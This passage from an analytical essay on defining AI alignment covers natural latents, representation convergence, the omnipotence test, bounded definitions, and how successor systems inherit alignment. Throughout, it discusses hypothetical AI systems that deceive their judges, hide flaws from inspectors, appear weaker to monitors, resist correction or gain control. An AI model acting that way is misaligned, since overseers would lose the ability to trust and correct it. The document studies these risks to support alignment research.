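Asking the programmers doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the program needs a concept of "programmer" that still applies after the same change. Some of the choices are also about values. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, so it includes carbon-14, but someone who had never heard of neutrons could not have made that choice. The essay compares this to deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people know that minds have parts,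 they have to decide how much they care about a creature that has only some of them.

On the changed-system question, a fact-based definition does better than an approval-based one because it refers to the same fact at every level of capability. But $\tau$ starts from one system's variables, so somebody has to find it again for each new system, and sometimes decide what it should be. This may be necessary long before any system discovers new physics, since a more efficient way to represent diamonds would also change the variables.

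### The reply that different learners find the same concepts

The mismatch may be rare. Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, expects many human concepts to have counterparts in any capable learner. For example, trees share a pattern, so an alien that examined one tree would learn something about the others. Researchers use the term "natural abstractions" for concepts that a wide range of minds would find useful.

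Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that for some concepts a translation must exist. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know $\Lambda$, learning about $X_1$ tells you nothing more about $X_2$.
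- Redundancy: you can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium can be inferred from either of two well-separated regions, and given the temperature, the regions' details are independent. Suppose Bob's variable also explains everything the two regions have in common. Temperature is one of those things, so his variable must determine the temperature even if he has no word for it. De Blanc's agent would therefore still find temperature in its quantum model, provided the new model explains what the regions have in common.

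The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his explanatory variable. To be sure of a translation whatever he uses, Alice needs $X_1$ and $X_2$ each to determine $\Lambda$, which is the redundancy condition.

If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. For example, if someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1000 times and then another 1000, the same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias can name the more frequent side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

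This is a real advance on hoping that concepts match, but it depends heavily on the choice of $X_1$ and $X_2$, as the vault example shows. If they are the footage from two cameras and the system can deceive both, neither shows whether the diamond is there, so "the diamond is in the vault" fails the redundancy condition. Both do show whether a diamond *appears* to be there, so the theorem guarantees a translation for the appearance, which is all the human simulator needs. A guarantee for the diamond itself would require evidence the system hasn't tampered with. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that even when a translation is guaranteed, someone still has to find out which words go with which variables.

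### Evidence that models share concepts

Wentworth and Lorell think that convergence is already largely the default. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the concept beforehand. Neural networks seem to contain much structure that people can interpret, and different networks seem to represent things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable, whatever data they learned from, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

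Huh and colleagues took 1024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model. They then found the ten captions nearest to its caption according to a language model, and counted how many of these belonged to the ten nearest images. More capable language models had more matches with the vision model. Studies from 2026 dispute what this shows.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. To correct for this, they paired inputs at random and measured how similar the networks still appeared. After the correction, most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items did not match.

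*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with far more images. With 1,024 images, a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million, they shared 0.8%. For a picture of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items rather than the nearest ten, agreement stayed about the same as the number of images grew. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

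Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, partly defend the hypothesis. The ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1024, so the larger test is stricter, which explains at least some of the drop. Shi and colleagues also show that Gröger and colleagues' correction can erase a trend because it applies to the best score over many pairs of layers. When they compared fixed layers, the trend with language model size remained. They regard convergence in overall structure as an open question.

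The vault's owner needs the system to distinguish a diamond from a fake that looks exactly like one, so agreement on broad categories isn't enough. But translation may still be possible when agreement is low. The direct translator requires only some function from the system's variables to "the diamond is here", and such a function can exist even if the system groups diamonds with very different things than a person would.

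These studies also compare models that classify or describe, whereas the vault's predictor forecasts the results of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence among models that make such forecasts is largely unexplored. Most importantly, agreement between two networks doesn't show that either agrees with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a test of whether brains share the common representation too. If they do, larger models and models trained on more kinds of task should match recordings of brain activity more closely. Even a close match wouldn't show whether a model has the particular concept a definition mentions.

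### Asking a model what it knows

Today's language models already use the word "diamond" correctly, but this doesn't settle whether the human concept applies inside them, because the human simulator would use the word correctly too. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to investigate what a model knows is some variation on asking it. But language models learn by predicting what people write, and Christiano and colleagues worry that, as models surpass people, it will become less clear whether a model's words express what it represents or predict what a person would say.

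Researchers can learn more from an experiment than from ordinary questions if they know a fact that the people whose answers the model learned from would get wrong. A model that reports the fact is not simulating those people, but it might still be simulating better-informed ones, such as the researchers, as with the operator and the hundred weaknesses. Success would therefore be good evidence about facts that some person could find out, but weaker evidence about the unknown property of transistors, where nobody can check the answer. Looking inside the network might give a different kind of evidence.

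### Concepts that people have not yet formed

A more capable system may also cause harms that people have no concept of. Wentworth observes that genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model of the world, so asking them to rank plans involving it would have been useless.

Natural latents give no guarantee here. Suppose two households draw water from the same contaminated well, and doctors who know nothing of infection treat their illnesses as unrelated. A system whose model includes the contamination has a variable that explains why both households fall ill. The theorem requires the doctors' model to predict the illnesses equally well and to explain the connection between them. Theirs does neither, so nothing in it has to correspond to "contaminated". To extend the optimistic reply to such cases, its defenders would have to show that people could acquire the concepts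 they lack in time to use them, and that the concepts people eventually formed would be the same as the system's.

That might be enough in the case of the well, because the doctors already cared about illness. It would not be enough if people had no settled attitude to the new thing. For example, a person who first learns that minds can be copied also has to decide whether deleting one of two copies harms anyone. Even if the system represents the copies perfectly and people understand its explanation, there may be no fact in either model that answers this question. So the reply would also have to show that existing values extend to new concepts in only one way, or else the definition must specify who decides.

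Christiano and colleagues argue that honest answers to unambiguous questions about ordinary things may be enough to define an acceptable goal, even for a very powerful system. People who remain safe and in control could form the new concepts later and then decide what they value. This depends on a few old concepts, such as "unharmed" and "in control", keeping clear meanings in the situations the system creates in the meantime. They may well stay clear when the system only guards a vault. But a system that could alter people's bodies or copy their minds would make the meaning of "unharmed" less clear, as the discovery of neutrons did for "carbon".

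## Whether a definition must hold at every level of capability

Systems that copy minds don't exist yet, so someone might reply that a definition of alignment only has to work for systems that people have or will soon have. Engineers normally work within limits like this. The council's bridge has a maximum load, and nobody calls it badly designed just because a thousand-tonne lorry would bring it down. A definition of alignment might also have a limit beyond which it isn't meant to apply.

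### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, sets no limit on capability. He asks developers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome by choosing it. The AI passes if they should expect it to stay aligned, avoid catastrophe or fail safely. If they predict that it would do harm, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the scenario.

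He compares this to a rocket. Suppose NASA found that four planets lining up would crash its software and make the engines explode. Even if the planets weren't due to line up for a hundred years, the engineers would conclude that the program handles some general case wrongly and that the planets had merely exposed the mistake. Similarly, suppose a system hides weak joints whenever it predicts that the town engineer will miss them. It behaves perfectly while she catches everything and cheats once it can predict exactly what she overlooks, although its way of choosing designs hasn't changed.

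Yudkowsky also gives the practical reason that people can't be confident about how fast a system might gain power or what it could do with that power. Programmers who plan to watch for sudden gains and press a pause button are assuming that no gain will be too fast for them to react. He would rather have the system detect any new capability itself and pause until someone approves its use. He also prefers lists of permitted plans to lists of forbidden ones, because a more capable system will find plans that nobody thought to forbid. He counts a system's search for a way around a security measure as a bug, even if the search is almost certain to find nothing.

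To pass the test, a system can notice that something strange has happened and "suspend to disk", meaning save its state and stop. It doesn't have to use unlimited power well, which may be impossible. Yudkowsky also accepts putting the computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defence.

However, a system with great power and ordinary knowledge can be more dangerous than an omniscient one. It might build ten thousand bridges out of a new composite without knowing, as an omniscient system would, that the material cracks after 80 years. A system could therefore be safe at the extreme that Yudkowsky describes and dangerous below it. His wider policy covers this case, because he wants an agent to stay harmless or fail safely whatever knowledge or capability it gains, including power without knowledge.

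### Systems whose parts are unequal

In the discussion under Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a commenter asks whether an AI made of many subsystems must be safe even if one subsystem becomes omniscient and the others don't. The commenter thinks this would be nice to have but very ambitious, and doubts it matters much. In their view, AI systems that design new AI systems are unlikely to overlook massive differences in power during normal operation, and designers may be able to say fairly precisely how large a difference is safe.

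In reply, one participant argues that if a system becomes unsafe when subsystem A is much smarter than subsystem B, its designers should have made it detect the gap and then limit A or shut down. The same participant asks what else would keep such a system safe. Another participant points out that the person who raised the objection claimed only that the situation was unlikely, not that the system would be safe in it.

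These positions are compatible, because a low probability can justify running a system without showing that its design is sound. The objection matters most for definitions that give the judge AI assistance, where one system produces work and another helps to check it. The oversight games described earlier attempt to measure how large a capability gap the checker can tolerate. But the reply requires something to measure how far ahead A is, and if B does the measuring, A may be able to appear weaker than it is.

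### Whether the problem itself changes

The rocket argument assumes that extreme cases reveal flaws already present in ordinary ones. In 2021 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued that some alignment problems arise only at certain levels of capability. He distinguished systems less capable than people, systems about as capable, and "wildly superintelligent" ones. He thought that researchers often confuse each other because they have different levels in mind.

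In his view, some problems fade as capability rises. A wildly superintelligent system would not misunderstand what people want, since it could write better papers on ethics than any human. It would probably also know whether any input would make it do something its operator disliked, which a system at roughly human level might not know. Getting the superintelligent system to answer honestly might be hard, though.

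Other problems get worse as systems become more capable. A weak system may make plans that people can't follow, but it isn't powerful enough to gain influence in secret, whereas a much stronger one may be. The stronger system may also reason with concepts that no person can grasp, and a developer who restricted it to reasoning that people can follow might fall behind competitors. One commenter cited hedge funds as a precedent, claiming that their most consistently profitable trading signals are the hardest to interpret, because rivals copy any signal they can understand.

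Shlegeris listed harmful side effects among the problems that fade as systems become more capable. Another commenter objected that a system built to make paperclips may understand that people consider human extinction a bad side effect and still proceed. Shlegeris agreed and removed side effects from the list. The same commenter accepted that unsafe exploration does fade, because a system that recognises its way of exploring is unsafe will look for a better one. That seems right only when the danger threatens the system's own goals.

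Wentworth replied that the core of the problem is the same at every level of capability. If a system could have provided what someone asked for but produced something else, he calls that an alignment problem, whether the system is a superintelligence or Google Maps. The main difference is how much harm results. He thinks an issue that arises at only one level usually isn't really about alignment. For instance, preventing an AI from doing anything very different from what it did in training might make it safer, but it wouldn't make it more aligned. Shlegeris considered this a reasonable definition of alignment, though not one that everybody uses, and thought there were still interesting differences between levels.

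Wentworth and Shlegeris disagree less than they seem to, because capability can change the test for alignment without changing the definition. Wentworth can be right about what alignment means while Shlegeris is right about what developers have to do. One commenter noted that developers can often make a weak system work by putting a person at some strategic point, but that this won't scale to more capable systems.

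What the operator wants is harder to keep fixed when the system is more capable. Shlegeris assumed that a superintelligence could answer any question about human values that people manage to state precisely. Another commenter replied that what people want is underdefined and may shift as they interact with such a system. Shlegeris agreed that it isn't clear how to find the right question. If capability makes "what the operator wants" less definite, it also becomes less definite whether a system meets the definition of alignment. Capability would then change the concept of alignment as well as the work of achieving it.

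### Power can outgrow wisdom

It is tempting to simplify these questions by imagining a system with no limits at all. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay warned that this hides how different abilities compare with each other. Suppose that Alice and Bob are AI systems whose power and wisdom both depend on a number $n$:

| System | Power | Wisdom | Wisdom divided by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $n$ | $n^2$ | $n$ |
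| Bob | $n^2$ | $n$ | $1/n$ |

As $n$ grows, the two systems, Alice and Bob, both become arbitrarily powerful and wise, so they look the same "in the limit". But when $n$ is 100, Alice has 100 units of wisdom for each unit of power, and Bob has one hundredth of a unit. The commenter would trust Alice far more than Bob at any given time.

The worry is that a system will become able to do something dangerous before it can do it safely. Being far wiser than people might not be enough to prevent this. The commenter observes that people are far better than chimpanzees at making AI safe but may still not be good enough. Bob could in principle rebuild himself to be more like Alice, but he might lack the wisdom to look for that option. The commenter admits that this may never be a problem in practice if even modestly superhuman wisdom makes a system extremely cautious.

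Intent alignment doesn't distinguish between Alice and Bob if both are trying to do what their operator wants. A guarantee of safety also requires a separate claim about competence. That claim should compare the system's wisdom with its own power, because Bob would look safe if his wisdom were compared with a human's.

### Carlsmith's bounded definition

Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, asks for much less than Yudkowsky does. He defines a superintelligent AI as one that is vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task, and a "minimal superintelligence" as one that only just qualifies. People have solved the alignment problem, in his sense, if they meet four conditions:

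- They have avoided a "loss of control", in which AIs that seek power in ways nobody intended become the dominant actors on the planet.
- They have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as help with curing diseases.
- They have built superintelligent AI agents.
- They can safely get those agents to do their main useful tasks about as well as the agents would if they were trying their hardest.

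Carlsmith's definition can be met with a minimal superintelligence. In his terms, people who refuse to build such agents have "avoided" the problem, and people who build them but can use them safely only for tasks such as mathematics have "handled" it. He considers both outcomes acceptable. He also lists five stricter standards that his definition does not require.

| Standard | What it requires | Why Carlsmith leaves it out |
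|---|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | People can safely build and use even the most powerful AI agents that are possible | Superintelligent AI can help with later steps, or warn that it can't make them safe |
| Fully competitive safety | They can do this as fast as extremely incautious rivals | Safety only has to be cheap enough for the competition that actually exists |
| Permanent safety | They never lose control | It tries to control the future too much |
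| Near-term safety | They keep control for the first few decades | It depends on what other people do, as well as on technical work |
| Complete alignment | The AI fully shares the values they would endorse after unlimited reflection | He doesn't think the main benefits require it |

The most important reason a definition need not hold at every level of capability is that a superintelligence trying to help people could work on making its successor safe. If it tried its hardest and still couldn't work out how, people would not have managed it by thinking ahead today. It could also tell people to stop work on the successor.

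Carlsmith's definition describes an achievement, whereas most of the definitions considered so far describe a property of a system. It deliberately leaves open what role the AI's motives play. Safely getting useful work out of a superintelligence by restricting what it can do could count as a solution, even if the AI would take over given the chance. The same AI would fail the omnipotence test. Yudkowsky wants developers to assume at first that every outer restriction will fail, while Carlsmith thinks limiting a superintelligence's options probably has a role.

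This disagreement depends on whether people could contain such a system. Carlsmith describes a traditional argument that a superintelligence with long-term goals would resist correction, and that neither outside limits nor rules such as "don't lie" would hold it back. On this argument, its goals would have to be exactly right. He doesn't accept this without further argument, and he suspects that people often assume an "aligned" superintelligence must be trustworthy with almost unlimited power. But he admits that solving the problem in his sense is "very much not enough" for lasting safety, because people could still lose control soon afterwards, for example if someone else's rogue AI is already at large.

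The plan also needs a stage at which AI systems are capable enough to help and still safe to use. Rogero (2025) denies that such a stage will exist in *We won’t get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*. A defender of the bounded demand can answer that the helpers needn't be too dumb to rebel if they are aligned, and that it may be much easier to align a system just capable enough to take over the research than a far more capable one. A critic can reply that nobody knows how to give even a weak system a specific goal. Whether the bounded demand is realistic depends largely on how the difficulty of alignment grows with capability.

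Even without a leap in capability, the world can also move outside the range of situations that a definition covers. A developer might hope only to teach an AI what counts as murder in today's world, not in a future where people can copy minds. But if the economy gradually comes to rely on systems that nobody understands, the world might leave that range within ten years.

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano allows that, under his definition, it may be meaningless to ask whether a very weak system is aligned. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay would find this odd. Humans are probably near the bottom of the range of physically possible capabilities, so it would be surprising if a useful definition applied far above their level but not below it. This is less surprising given that a thermostat has no concept of its owner and so can't have aims about them, whereas a system far above human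 level would be able to form that concept.

### Local and asymptotic alignment

*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a 2026 essay by a writer who uses the name plex, argues that progress on making current AI products well behaved is not progress on making superintelligence safe. Plex complains that AI companies increasingly use "alignment" for systems that do approximately what people ask. This kind of alignment is easier to test and makes products more useful straight away. But by plex's standard, a system is not aligned in the original sense if someone could use it to discover a new kind of AI that ignores its safeguards.

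The essay gives a reason to expect a system's capabilities to improve without its alignment improving too. When a system attempts a task, the result shows whether it succeeded, so its capabilities get direct feedback. Its alignment gets feedback only from tests or other signals that people design, and these may measure only a proxy for what people want. Experiments also become less reliable when the system knows it is in an experiment and is more capable than the experimenter.

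A commenter suggested more precise terms, which plex preferred. Alignment is *local* if the evidence for it is strong enough to cover a known range of conditions. It is *asymptotic* if there is reason to be confident that uncertainty about the system's alignment falls as it does more work. The range that matters here is mainly time and further development. A model that behaved well on every possible input today would be a great success, but the commenter is more interested in what its behaviour leads to further and further into the future.

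If each increase in capability carries a 2% risk that the system stops being aligned, the probability that it is still aligned after 50 increases is only 36%. If the risk instead halves each time, the probability never falls below about 96%, however many increases follow. But if the risk falls more slowly, as 2% divided by the number of the increase (2%, 1%, 0.67%, and so on), the probability is still about 75% after a million increases but eventually approaches zero. Asymptotic alignment in a useful sense therefore requires the risk to fall fast enough that the sum of the risks over all increases stays small.

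Nobody knows which pattern real systems follow. The commenter thinks experiments might one day show that a system gets better at seeking out good things as it becomes more capable, but doesn't yet trust current methods to show this. Success should probably include the model confidently predicting that it or a successor will eventually be able to prove its alignment formally. Any model could make that prediction, so people would also have to check that it was justified.

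Several replies dispute plex's standard. One commenter calls it a strawman because no generally intelligent system could meet it. Suppose safety researchers ask an isolated model to write an attack on other models' safeguards so they can learn to defend against it. Writing the attack might be the right thing to do, in which case an aligned model could be used for something plex's standard rules out. The same commenter asks why current methods should fail on more capable models. If a company trains its models to follow a written constitution, each new model might hold to those principles more deeply than the last.

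Another reply is that the model needn't provide all the protection. Governments could use surveillance to stop people from building dangerous AI, as they do with nuclear weapons. How aligned a system has to be therefore depends on the society around it. If developers gave everybody a superintelligence's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the system would have to resist being retrained for dangerous research, which is probably infeasible.

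plex answers that a world meant to survive indefinitely needs a system that nobody can use to destroy it, but concedes that the essay doesn't explain why each current method would fail. Another participant thinks this gets the burden of proof backwards, since companies should have to show that their methods will work.

The objection about the isolated model succeeds against plex's particular test, because what a person can do with a system isn't the same as what the system is trying to do. It doesn't affect the distinction between local and asymptotic alignment. A constitution that each model holds more deeply would be a case of asymptotic alignment, but the commenter offers it as a possibility without evidence. The burden of proof depends on the claim. Someone who says only that a current model is well behaved doesn't need to show that its successors will be, but someone who calls superintelligence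 safe on those grounds does.

### A demand that bounded definitions can meet

Carlsmith has good reasons for not requiring a method that works at every level of capability. But a limit on a method is different from an unstated limit in a definition. For example, the definition based on user ratings is plausible only while users can recognise bad answers, and it doesn't include that condition.

The weakest demand that rules this out is that a definition must state any limit its verdict relies on in what the system can do or find out, and must not call the system aligned beyond that limit. The test is to imagine that the system gains knowledge or power while its aims and the operator's wishes stay the same. If the definition would still call the system aligned only because it can now fool its judge, the definition was relying on a limit it didn't state.

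User ratings and simple approval fail, as does "it has behaved as intended so far", which may be true only because the system hasn't had an opportunity to do otherwise. One could repair an approval-based definition by restricting it to kinds of task on which the judge has a measured record of catching faults, even when the system is trained to win her approval. The definition would then give no verdict on other tasks. Kim and colleagues' comparison with human performance passes because they say it doesn't apply to superintelligence. Intent alignment also passes, since fooling the operator doesn't make a system count as trying to serve her, but it still needs an account of what she wants from options she can't understand.

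Carlsmith could accept this demand, because it doesn't require anyone to align the most powerful systems possible. It is also weaker than the omnipotence test because a definition can meet it by covering very little. People who rely on such a definition need to know when a system has exceeded the stated limit, and to treat the lack of a verdict beyond that limit as a reason for caution. If the council's system has earned its record on girder bridges, that record doesn't justify calling it aligned when it starts designing in composites.

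## Whether a definition covers successors and self-modified versions

A system's track record can also stop being a useful guide when the system builds its own replacement. Suppose the council's bridge designer trains a new model to take over the work on composites. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano says that an aligned assistant may build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. So the designer could sincerely try to serve the council and still leave it with a successor that hides weak joints. Intent alignment correctly classifies the designer as aligned and the successor as unaligned, but the council learns little about the system it will rely on next year from knowing that the designer is aligned.

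### How much AI research AI systems now lead

This gap made little difference while people did nearly all the work of building new models. Anthropic's figures suggest that this is changing quickly. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close direction. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

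IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and Slack messages of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of different sizes. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. If that model overrated AI's contribution, the 26% is too high. Overrating would explain the rise since February only if the model's ratings had also become much more generous since then, or if the earlier figure came from a stricter rating.

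Some outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found that human researchers remained in control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, arguing that publishing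 what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He also summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, though it called this assessment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

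For now, people and AI systems build the next model together. This is not recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously.

### A definition that successors inherit

A definition can close the gap by covering what a system builds as well as how it behaves. In this report's own formulation, the aligned systems are the largest set in which each member behaves acceptably and builds only members of the set.

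"Builds" includes training a new model and modifying oneself. "Behaves acceptably" stands for whichever standard one prefers, such as trying to do what the operator wants. If $P(x)$ means that system $x$ behaves acceptably and $B(x)$ is the collection of systems that $x$ builds, then the aligned systems are the largest set $S$ for which

$$x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; P(x) \text{ and } B(x) \subseteq S.$$

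This looks circular, because the set appears in its own description. It would be viciously circular if nobody could classify a system without first classifying its successor, and then the successor's successor, without end. But one can find the set without knowing in advance who belongs to it. Start with a list of all systems and cross out those that behave unacceptably. Then cross out every system that builds a crossed-out one, and repeat until there is nothing left to cross out. For example:

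| System | Behaviour | What it builds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Designs sound bridges | B and C | Out in the third round |
| B | Designs sound bridges | Nothing | Stays in |
| C | Designs sound bridges | D | Out in the second round |
| D | Hides weak joints | Nothing | Out in the first round |
| E | Designs sound bridges | An exact copy of itself, which does the same | Stays in |

So a system belongs to the set exactly when it and all its descendants behave acceptably, a condition that can be stated without referring to the set.

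System E shows why the definition uses the largest set. If we built the set from the bottom up, we would admit a system only after admitting everything it builds. E could be admitted only after its copy, and that copy only after the next one, so none would ever be admitted, although none does anything wrong. Starting with all systems and removing those that violate the condition avoids this problem. The largest set is also unique, because merging any two sets that meet the condition produces a set that meets it too. Mathematicians call such definitions coinductive and use them for processes that may never end.

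The inherited definition depends on its standard for acceptable behavior. If "behaves acceptably" means that a judge approves, then a line of systems that each fool the judge counts as aligned. The definition also counts system A as misaligned because of something two generations later that A may have had no way to foresee. It is therefore better suited to deciding whether to let A build anything than to deciding whether A deserves praise or blame, for which intent alignment is more appropriate.

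$B(x)$ should contain whatever the system would build in the circumstances that the definition claims to cover. If it contained only what the system actually builds, a system that had never had the chance to build anything would pass too easily. When people and models develop a successor together, it has no single parent system. In a company where Claude leads a quarter of the work, it may make more sense to ask whether the whole process, including the staff and their checks, produces only acceptable systems.

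### The chance that a property lasts fifty generations

Nobody can observe all of a system's descendants, so any practical verdict will be probabilistic. If the first system behaves acceptably and each generation keeps that property with probability $p$, the chance that the property survives $n$ generations is $p^n$. Over 50 generations, that chance is about 0.61 when $p$ is 0.99 and about 0.95 when $p$ is 0.999. Nobody has measured $p$ for a real system. Fifty generations needn't take long. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, or roughly one every six weeks. At that pace, 50 would take just under six years.

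The calculation assumes that each system builds one successor, that the risk is independent of what happened in earlier generations, and that nobody repairs a line that has lost the property. If each system instead builds two successors, there are 62 descendants after five generations, and the chance that all of them keep the property falls to 54%.

Assuming independence can make the estimated risk too high or too low. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the method of building successors is faulty and fails at once, and a 99% chance that it always works. The first successor has the property with probability 0.99, as before, but now the fiftieth does too. All the risk comes at the beginning, where a good test might find the fault. If instead small errors accumulate, so that the risk starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each generation, the chance that the property survives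 50 generations falls to about 17%.

Repair makes later systems more likely to behave acceptably, but it doesn't change how earlier ones behaved. If people have a 10% chance of fixing a faulty line in each generation, the fiftieth system has about a 91% chance of behaving acceptably. The chance that no system went wrong is still 61%, and some of the faulty ones may have done irreversible damage.

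It is better to catch a faulty successor before it starts work. If each generation fails 1% of the time and inspectors catch nine failures in ten, the risk per generation falls to about 0.1%, and the chance of no uncaught failure over 50 generations rises from 61% to 95%. Inspectors need time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, for an initial 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

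Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that the decisive stretch of self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude, so the waits would total 84 days. The right length depends on how long people need to find a fault that a system may be hiding, and no one knows how long that is. A wait also helps only if somebody uses it to look for faults. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week and, as Raj reports, passes about 50 of them to people. AI systems therefore already do most of the checking, and inspectors who catch nine faults in ten today might catch fewer as the successors improve.

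### Trusting a successor whose actions one cannot predict

A parent system could try to check its successor itself, but it can't go through a more capable successor's future actions one at a time, because a system that could predict all of them could already do whatever the successor does. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described this problem in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). The title refers to Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found that authors can't work out in detail what characters far cleverer than themselves would do.

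An AI system that builds a more capable successor can't predict exactly what the successor will do, so it has to base its trust on general facts about how the successor makes decisions. Vingean reflection is the problem of doing this reliably. The engineers who built Deep Blue faced a milder version of this problem. They couldn't predict its moves, or they could have beaten the world champion themselves, but they could still expect it to play well because they knew how it chose its moves.

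### The Löbian obstacle

The problem is easiest to state for a system that acts only on proof. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such systems in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). "Tiling" agents approve of building agents similar to themselves, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Let $T$ be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough to do arithmetic. The parent takes an action only if it has a proof in $T$ that the action is safe. It is thinking about building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory but finds proofs much faster. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The parent might reason as follows:

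1. I may build the successor only if $T$ proves that whatever the successor does is safe.
2. I can read the successor's program, so $T$ proves that it takes an action $a$ only when $\Box\,\text{safe}(a)$ holds.
3. To conclude that $a$ really is safe, I need $T$ to prove $\Box\,\text{safe}(a) \rightarrow \text{safe}(a)$, or "if $T$ proves $a$ safe, then $a$ is safe".

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks the third step, even though the parent relies on $T$ every time it acts. The theorem says that if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. So the parent can prove the statement in step 3 only for actions that $T$ already proves safe. It would have to find those proofs itself, one action at a time, which is the work it wanted the successor to do.

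Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and add "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ as an extra axiom. The enlarged theory proves that $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, because otherwise $\varphi$ would be true. It follows that adding "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory has now proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So "$\varphi$ is false" contradicts $T$, which means that $T$ proves $\varphi$.

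The designer can't solve this problem by adding the missing principle as an axiom. If $T$ included, for every statement, the axiom that the statement is true if $T$ proves it, then by Löb's theorem $T$ would prove every statement. It would prove that each bridge is safe, including the one with the hidden joint, so the parent would approve anything.

### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

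A parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, and let each later theory extend the one before it in the same way. A system that uses $T_{50}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_{49}$, because $T_{50}$ includes the axiom that whatever $T_{49}$ proves is true. But each generation can prove less than the one before, even though successors are meant to be improvements. The fiftieth successor uses $T_0$ and can't approve a successor like itself, so the line ends there unless someone outside it intervenes.

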